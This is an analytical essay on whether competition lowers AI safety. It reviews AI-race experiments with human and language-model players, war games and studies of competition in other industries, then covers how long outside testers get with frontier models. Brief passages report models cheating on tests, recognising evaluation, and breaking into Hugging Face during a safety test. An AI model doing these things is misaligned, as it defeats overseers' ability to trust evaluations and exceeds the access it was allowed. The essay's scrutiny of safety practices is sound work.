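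Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. But people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their measured appetite for risk did not predict how often they did so.

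The researchers then added the 10% group, in which Unsafe play rose to 64%. This is weak evidence that people respond to danger once it almost disappears, because the new group played later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant when the regressions adjust for nationality and other traits.

These results also fit poorly with the theory behind the task. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population by imitation. In the model's sharpest form, Unsafe play is nearly universal at low risk and collapses once the maximum risk passes about 60%. People showed no such collapse. The model comes close to their behaviour only when the researchers add a lot of randomness, and a match obtained that way is a weak test of the theory.

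### Copying a rival's move

After their registered predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, for players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just chosen it (coefficient 0.607). For a player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, that means a 65% chance.

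The researchers chose this exploratory analysis after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. The kind of regression they had originally planned gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times higher, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own baseline, which can absorb some of the copying, so 0.282 may be too low. Copying a rival is also common in repeated games unrelated to technology. Copying probably happened here, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

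The evidence about race position is weaker. In the fullest regression, being further ahead is associated with less Unsafe play (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), which is consistent with people gambling to catch up. The result is no longer significant when the player's opening move is left out (p = 0.113). It also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. If a player has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect changes sign. These results give little support to the title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development.

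Even the copying result is only an association, because by the fourth round each player's choices have influenced the other's, and no regression can fully separate the two. The researchers matched players at random, so a rival's first move cannot depend on the player's temperament. Any difference in second-round play between players whose rival opened with Safe and those whose rival opened with Unsafe would therefore be much easier to interpret.

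The experiment could not show the effect of competition. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the private risk and kept the rival and the reward for winning the same in every group. They conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but everyone in their experiment faced the same amount of it. They cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took bigger gambles when more of the prize went to the winner. Those experiments are better evidence that competition matters, although few involved a repeated choice between speed and safety.

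### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI language models in the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check on their work. The team recalculated the human results from the original data and got a copying coefficient of 0.606, which confirms the arithmetic but adds no new human players.

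The main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five of them small and inexpensive. Each model played against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human rate.

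Responses to danger differed greatly, which the averages do not show. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk, for people and for the five models with a full breakdown.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
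| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the risk was low and almost never when the risk was high, so its average Unsafe rate of 33% does not reflect its behavior in any one race.

Pham and colleagues also grouped the races by how the first five rounds were played and found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among people. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of the patterns.

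This comparison is a little unfair, because sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty different people, and one person would also be repetitive. But the repetition matters if many companies take advice from the same model. Suppose several AI companies asked it whether to release a product or test it for another month. Human executives would differ in temperament, whereas the model might give every company similar advice at the same time. That could make the whole industry more careful or more reckless, depending on the model.

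The model's answer would also depend on how a company described itself, so an executive who told an AI adviser that the company was bold might get a bold recommendation simply for that reason. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions describing the executive's attitude to risk at one of six levels. Models played Unsafe more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious, by between 50 and 98 percentage points depending on the model. Among people, average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% whatever their measured appetite for risk.

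The game is very different from a real release decision, where an adviser would have test results and some idea of who might get hurt. It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in depth only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much weaker model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Showing it the payoffs and risks of its next move raised its Unsafe play from 52% to 61%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The stronger models may well have understood the race, but their choices are hard to interpret until someone tests whether they did.

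### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. This seems to provide the missing test of competition, because it varies the number of rivals.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time against one rival and at least 84% of the time against two or more. Pham and colleagues rightly do not attribute this difference to group size, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and they did not run a matching two-company version. When all companies choose Safe, each earns 1 unit per round if there are two companies but loses 0.2 if there are five.

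The larger races also show why it is hard to measure how being ahead affects a player's choices. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, as expected if players take more risks to catch up. With the boldest descriptions the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Unsafe moves are faster, so a player who makes many of them is more likely to be in the lead, and the reversal need not mean that leading made the model reckless. The same effect could be distorting the estimates for people.

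### War games with governments and companies

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, includes the negotiation, secrecy and threats of real races, which a choice between two buttons cannot capture. Players usually form four teams, two representing states such as the United States and China and two representing technology companies. On each turn, every team secretly picks up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, and a facilitator then determines what happens. The game tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours.

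*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024; published in *Futures* in 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The technology companies generally ended up racing each other. They often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it a lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

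Cooperation was hard to achieve and usually came from the top down. Only a few games produced agreements, and teams often broke them. No team delayed deploying an AI system because of safety concerns.

That last finding is striking because the settings included AI companies and conferences of Effective Altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe, and such players might be expected to be unusually cautious. But they would also have known the standard story in which an AI race ends badly, and some may have acted it out. Destroying an imaginary world also had no real consequences for them, and a game in which every team pauses for safety would be dull.

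Gruetzemacher and colleagues had documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied on the memories of three senior facilitators, collected in structured interviews by an expert in eliciting such judgements. People probably remember a dramatic betrayal longer than a quiet compromise. "A few games with agreements" is therefore about as precise as the evidence allows, and turning it into a rate would be a mistake.

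The facilitators also helped to design the game and wrote up the results. A facilitator who believes that races are dangerous can make them dangerous in the game, even unintentionally, by deciding that a rushed system fails or that a treaty is easy to evade. One of the paper's research questions was which insights decision-makers need to hear. That is a reasonable question for teachers, but it tends to produce lessons more than measurements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say openly that they designed the game mainly for teaching and that it is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

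Better records are possible. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game, organisers survey players before and after a session and observe them during it. The surveys could show whether players leave more worried than they arrived. To learn how often cooperation survives, someone, preferably with no stake in the game, would also have to log every agreement and betrayal as it happened.

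Every game put rival teams in a race, so even perfect records would not allow a comparison with games that had no race. Axios introduced the project as one that "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, which is too strong. Ross Gruetzemacher also told Axios that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. His observation is interesting because he has watched many games, but it does not come from replaying the same game under different presidents.

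War games are more useful for suggesting what to look for. The players repeatedly promised caution to a regulator and neglected it in private, though the published rules contained no instruction to do so. The game-theory models leave out companies that behave this way.

### The missing experiment

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention "alternative conditions" games, which are policy games that compare people's decisions in different environments. An experiment on AI races could compare people's decisions with and without a rival.

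Having some participants play Fernández Domingos and Han's task alone would help show how much of the Unsafe play is due to competition. Each solo player would get 50 units at the end regardless of speed, plus 1 unit for every Safe round and 2 for every Unsafe one, with the same chance of a setback as in the race. At a maximum risk of 60%, a solo player who wanted the highest expected earnings would never choose Unsafe. In the race, people chose it 56% of the time. If solo players chose it just as often, boredom, confusion or a taste for gambling would explain the result better than competition. If they chose it 10% of the time, most of the Unsafe play in the race would be due to competition.

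Another group could play for a prize that depends on speed, but against a hidden target instead of a person. The researchers would draw the target from the distances that earlier players had covered. Comparing this group with the others would separate the effect of the prize from the reaction to an opponent's moves. This matters in practice because publishing what rivals are doing might calm people who race out of suspicion, but would do little to reduce the incentive the prize creates.

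The experiment should also include a disaster that hits both players. In the original task the loser is safe, so at high risk a player can do better by staying slightly behind. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who matches every move can expect about 7 units. One who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, faces no setback and keeps about 17. If the winner's setback wiped out both players, staying behind would yield less than 2 units, while matching the rival would still yield 7. The original task may therefore understate how hard people would race when the danger is shared.

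The risk of a shared catastrophe could also reduce racing, because people might hold back to protect each other. In the formal models, whether this risk deters racing depends on whether slowing down reduces the danger. Researchers could test this by fixing the chance of disaster in one version of a game and letting it depend on the players' choices in another.

Running five versions of the experiment with 300 people each would be inexpensive. Fernández Domingos and Han paid each participant £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, so payments would total at most £10,500.

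## Evidence from science and other industries

Economists have measured how quality changes with competition in fields with thousands of cases to compare. Protein researchers did worse work when they raced to publish first, and New York garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars in emissions tests. But in England, a reform that made hospitals compete for patients reduced deaths. Whether competition improves or harms quality seems to depend mostly on what customers reward.

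### Racing to publish first

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures such as how much detail the data can resolve. These scores allowed Hill and Stein to measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the topic.

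Their sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite the structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a structure as part of a race if another team was working on the same protein at the same time. They measured speed as the time from collecting the data to depositing the structure.

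A protein at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with 6% for one at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that usually took nearly two years. These structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between the median and the 25th percentile.

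Important proteins might have worse structures because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, shrinks the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared most scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. Their high-potential structures were also worse than their low-potential ones, but by only about 0.3 standard deviations. Among other scientists, the gap was 0.4 standard deviations larger, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They assume that importance and difficulty are equally correlated in both groups.

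The most direct comparison is less convincing, because structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others but were of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that a record of actual races is a poor measure of that fear. They also compared structures of human proteins, which attract more races, with those of other species, and found that the human ones were of lower quality. That comparison is valid only if competition is the sole reason for the difference in quality.

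A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was very probably doing similar work said they expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely said 17. The first group also planned fewer checks, but their score for care was only 3.4% lower. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. People may not like to admit that they would be less careful, so the true effect on care could be larger.

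### What the hurried structures cost

Hurried work does little damage if others can easily build on it. But improving a protein structure usually means growing new crystals and repeating the experiment. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually closed about 75% of the quality gap, but the best version on average appeared four years after the first.

To estimate the cost, they counted the structures that scientists had solved again and multiplied by the price of solving one. The estimates run from $1.5 billion under the strictest count (18,963 repeats at $80,000 each) to $8.8 billion under the loosest (54,816 repeats at $160,000 each). At their preferred price of $120,000, the range is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

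These figures probably overstate the cost of repeated work. Scientists would have solved some protein structures again without any race, if only because their equipment improved, and the loosest count includes repeats that brought no improvement. But the estimate leaves out delays to research that needed a better structure, such as drug design.

### When customers want a lenient test

Unlike most users of a protein structure, who want accuracy, a driver taking an old car to an emissions test usually just wants it to pass. New York State licenses private garages to run these tests at a fixed price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage cannot attract drivers with a discount.

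Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these facilities from 2007 to 2010. The pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since about 7% of cars fail, this is equivalent to passing roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first rival appeared to make about three times as much difference as the average one, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

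Garages had a financial reason to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and servicing and repairing one car could bring in more than $2,000 a year, far more than the test fee.

Other patterns point to cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before the test, and the rules made this easier to get away with on cars built before the 2001 model year. Competition was associated with higher pass rates for those cars but made almost no difference for newer ones. Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Garages in their first year responded to rivals more strongly than established ones, perhaps because they had few regular customers and most new garages soon closed.

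Bennett and colleagues also looked at fleet facilities, which test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities fell by about 0.8 points per neighbouring garage, which suggests that crowding alone does not make tests lenient. Because the rates fell rather than staying level, fleets in crowded areas probably differ in other ways, which makes the comparison imperfect. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively show causation, because garages choose where to open.

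The effect is also small compared with the cheating that happens anyway. Bennett and colleagues cite studies estimating that, under an older type of test, garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Competition seems to have worsened an existing problem, as a risk amplifier does.

### Deadlines without rivals

Competition could damage safety by leaving less time for checks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deadlines but no rival, so researchers can study time pressure there separately from competition. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for faster decisions, and it promises to decide 90% of applications within ten months.

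In 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove unsafe. The FDA found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives Carpenter's corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 near-deadline drugs, 15% later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so a few errors can change them noticeably.

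The two sides also disagreed about which drugs were near a deadline. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes an FDA official as saying that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28% were in the near-deadline group.

Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded that the follow-up also contained errors and ignored other obvious explanations. With cleaned data and further adjustments, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had answered the original study for the agency, so the check was not disinterested, but it could still be correct.

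Later work again linked approvals near the deadline to safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, which analyzed 222 treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, reports a rate of later safety problems 1.9 times as high for near-deadline approvals (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Some of these drugs were probably in Carpenter's data too, since the periods overlap. The same analysis reports a rate less than half as high for drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Short reviews are therefore not dangerous in themselves, perhaps because the easiest cases finish first. Similarly, difficult drugs may reach the deadline because reviewers have doubts about them, in which case the deadline does not make them unsafe.

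Public holidays provide a better test, because a drug's difficulty has no obvious connection with the calendar. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice an even monthly share. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs whose approvals were most rushed. Regulators may still leave their most doubtful cases until the end of the year, but the finding makes it less likely that difficult drugs explain the whole pattern.

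### When competition saved lives

In 2006, the English government began to make National Health Service hospitals compete for patients. Before then, local public agencies bargained with hospitals over price and quantity, and doctors referred patients to whatever was available. *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that the reform gave every patient a choice of five hospitals and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Patients also received information on the quality and timeliness of care.

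*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) examined results at 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. Hospitals can compete only if patients have a realistic alternative, so competition should have had the greatest effect where it was most feasible. In those areas, patients were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

This is stronger causal evidence than the emissions study, because the competition came from a change in national policy. But the reform changed choice, information and prices together, so Gaynor and colleagues could not fully separate their effects. The result might have been different if patients had been given a choice without information, or if prices had stayed open to bargaining.

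### What decides the direction

New York's garages and England's hospitals both competed at fixed prices, with opposite results for safety. Both could attract customers only by offering what those customers valued, which was surviving treatment for patients and a passing test result for drivers.

| | Protein structures | Emissions tests | English hospitals after 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What wins customers or credit** | Being first | A pass | Good, prompt care |
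| **Who suffers from poor quality** | Mostly later researchers | People who breathe the air | The patients themselves |
| **Price** | None | Fixed | Fixed |
| **Result of more competition** | Lower quality | More lenient tests | Fewer deaths |

Economists often ask whether buyers can see quality, which matters because patients cannot choose a safer hospital without some idea of which one it is. But visibility alone does not keep quality high under competition. Anyone can look up the quality scores of a protein structure, and scientists who raced still produced worse structures because the credit went to whoever finished first.

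A seller that bears the harm has a reason to be careful even if its customers notice nothing. An airline whose plane crashes loses the aircraft, crew members and probably future passengers. A garage that wrongly passes a car pays nothing for the pollution and risks only its licence. That risk was small in New York in 2010, when Bennett and colleagues report that nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every garage, and complaints from customers led to 66 revoked licences and 109 suspensions.

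The effect of prices depends on the other conditions. When prices are fixed, sellers compete only on quality as the customer sees it, which helps if the customer wants safety and hurts if the customer wants leniency. When sellers set their own prices, they can also compete on price, but a price war can leave less money for precautions that nobody notices. Free prices do not always harm quality. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which car dealers with more rivals kept more cars in stock, which any customer can see. However, none of the three main studies covers a market where sellers set their own prices.

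### Applying the conditions to AI

Customers can judge some kinds of AI safety much more easily than others. A hospital can test a diagnostic model on its own past cases and reject one that makes too many mistakes. It cannot easily tell whether the same model would help someone design a pathogen, and it would gain little by paying extra for a model that wouldn't. Competition should therefore make AI products more reliable in everyday use but do much less to reduce the risk of misuse or loss of control.

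Some customers may even prefer weaker safeguards. A user whose request is refused can try a competing model, much like a driver who takes a car that failed inspection to another station. The comparison is imperfect because many refusals are mistakes, and correcting them improves the product without making it more dangerous. But a developer that sees only that customers are leaving may struggle to tell mistaken refusals from justified ones.

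The same problem could affect outside auditors. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Bond issuers pay for their own ratings, so they have a reason to prefer a generous agency. If AI developers can choose and pay their own auditors, competition between auditors could make audits easier to pass.

Lost customers and liability can make an AI developer bear part of the harm it causes, but no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. Beyond that point, the share it bears shrinks as the harm grows, so these pressures protect less against larger disasters.

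AI companies also set their own prices, so a new developer can attract customers with a discount instead of weaker safeguards. A new garage in New York did not have that option. But a discount reduces what the developer earns from each customer, and a developer short of money could spend less on safety testing without its customers noticing.

Hill and Stein add two conditions that matter particularly for races, one of which is that coming second must be much worse than coming first. In science, the first team permanently gets most of the credit, whereas an AI company that releases a model second can still sell it and may lead with the next one. But executives who believe that an early lead will become permanent have as much reason to hurry as any scientist.

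Their other condition is that extra time must improve quality. This is plausible for pre-deployment testing, where another month allows more tests and time to fix the faults they reveal. It is less certain for research into controlling very capable systems, because that research may depend on unpredictable breakthroughs. Slowing down would still give researchers more chances of a breakthrough, but a delay of a few weeks might achieve nothing.

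### Where the comparison breaks down

Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they mostly compete in one global market. Bennett and colleagues could compare garages with no rivals to garages with one or six, but there is no second AI industry with fewer companies to compare with this one. If the New York pattern also held for AI, going from one developer to two would matter most, and a merger that cut six developers to five would make little difference. This is a guess, because six developers with billions of dollars at stake may behave very differently from six neighbourhood garages.

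An AI disaster could harm many people who are not customers of the company responsible. The hospital result is therefore a poor guide to the worst risks, since the patients who chose a hospital were also the ones who would suffer from bad care. Emissions testing is a closer comparison, because everyone in the neighbourhood breathes the exhaust. But a later test can still catch a polluting car, just as a later team can solve a protein structure again, whereas an AI company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

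Averages can also hide the most serious harm. Bennett and colleagues calculate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years, a small share of the 28 million emissions tests. But they also cite measurements in which the dirtiest 5% of cars produced half of all emissions. If the extra passes went to such cars, the added pollution would equal that of about a million ordinary cars. Slightly looser AI safety checks could be similarly harmful if the few extra models they let through were the most dangerous ones.

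AI catastrophes would be too rare for researchers to measure the effect of competition by counting them. If competition doubled the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 2%, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would fall from 61% to 36%. Even 50 years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that competition was harmless. Researchers can learn more, and much sooner, from how long companies test their models and what they publish about the results.

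## How long AI companies test and what they publish

Outside experts had months to test OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Most published testing periods for leading models since late 2024 range from three working days to three weeks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had had six months with GPT-4, but that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside groups only days with its newest models. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

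### Outside testers' time, model by model

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. In the table, Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent evaluators like METR, and AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

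| Model | Release | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began 7 months before; access time not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
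| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
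| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times rose and fell rather than declining steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to 8 days, then fell to three working days. The steep drop comes between GPT-4o and o1-preview, where the OpenAI entries also switch from a group of recruited experts, who saw the model at several stages of training, to a single organisation running its own tests. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the change in the kind of testing.

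The list also leaves out every model whose developer disclosed no testing period. If companies are more willing to publish long testing periods than short ones, testers typically had access for less time than the table suggests.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes a testing period of at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. No model released since then has clearly met that standard. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received it exactly four weeks before release. However, METR's work took three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release day. AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the recommended minimum.

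A company's total testing time could still be much longer than any of these figures. Its staff can start testing early versions during training, months before outsiders see the model, and several outside groups can work in parallel. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had more than 70 experts attack versions of GPT-5 over several weeks. Three days of testing by AISI could follow three months of internal testing or hardly any, and the figures for outsiders don't show which.

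By July 2026, some testers had days with a model where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They couldn't always use all of that time for testing, because they often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap.

### When less time is enough

OpenAI's defence is partly plausible. A tester with ready-made automated tests can do in an afternoon what might once have taken weeks of writing questions and grading answers. A model also needs less checking if it differs little from its predecessor. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel" systems, which leaves room for shorter tests of minor updates. METR had studied GPT-5 a few months earlier, so two weeks of testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have been as thorough as a much longer test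 of an unfamiliar model.

Better access can also compensate for a short testing period. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access, where testers see only a model's output, from white-box access, where they can examine its internal workings and retrain it. Testers who can read a model's step-by-step reasoning can better tell whether it was unable to do a dangerous task or refused to. But Charnock and colleagues also explain that extra time lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that malfunction and run them again. They acknowledge that longer tests take up the developer's staff and can delay a release.

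Efficiency is a poor explanation for shorter testing when testers run out of time. Apollo Research first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and gave no formal assessment, because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Automation speeds up existing tests, but new models increasingly need new ones. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models now cheat more on tests and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

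The time a company allows for testing before release is also becoming a less complete measure of its caution. Shortly before Axios published its article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that a capable model with the wrong goals could do harm during training or internal tests, before its release. Outside testing could therefore start too late to prevent harm, even if a company allows a month for it before release.

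### The gap between releases

When companies release models more often, they give up more with each week of testing, because that week is a larger share of the time before a model's successor replaces it. In miclchen's list, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o are 14 months apart, and the later entries are two to five months apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after that. A test of 20 business days would have taken up half of the eight-week gap.

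The true intervals were shorter, because the list covers only models with a disclosed testing period. It omits GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Which releases count as major is also a matter of judgement, and the companies' version numbers are a poor guide.

More frequent releases do not necessarily mean less testing overall. Two weeks of testing before each of six releases a year adds up to twelve weeks, less than half of the six months reported for GPT-4, but each test can build on what the previous one found. This works as long as each model is only slightly more capable than the last. If a model is suddenly much more capable, two weeks may be far too little, and nobody will know that in advance.

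### What system cards leave out

A reader of a system card needs to know how hard a test was and how the model's score compares with an expert's. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They chose these three reports, all from spring 2025, because they were some of the most detailed at the time. Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included specifying what result would prove its conclusions wrong.

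Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.
- **o3:** OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. On a harder version, where a model has to pick out every correct answer, the test's creators later found that o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier version had hidden the improvement.
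- **Claude Opus 4:** Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether it tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements before finalizing the scores. Their findings are based on what the companies wrote about their tests, which may make a test seem more or less careful than it was.

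### Scoring the companies

Several groups score companies' wider safety practices. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each area on the American scale, from A (4.0) to F (0). They drew on public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
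|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Four companies' grades fell and one rose, but letter grades exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed its previous C+ by 0.02 points. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. The broad ranking is more trustworthy than a change of a third of a grade for any one company.

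The institute openly wants the index to pressure companies to improve. One of its experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says alongside the results that the race has become more extreme. Graders who already hold that view are not ideal judges of whether competition is lowering standards, even if they know the field well. Companies have also complained about the index. In July 2025, Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the summer edition had not captured all of its safety work.

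*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and risk reduction. The scores do not measure safety. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Much of the drop could come from changes to the index, which added questions and assessed companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31. The new companies cannot explain Meta's drop, but the new questions might explain part of it.

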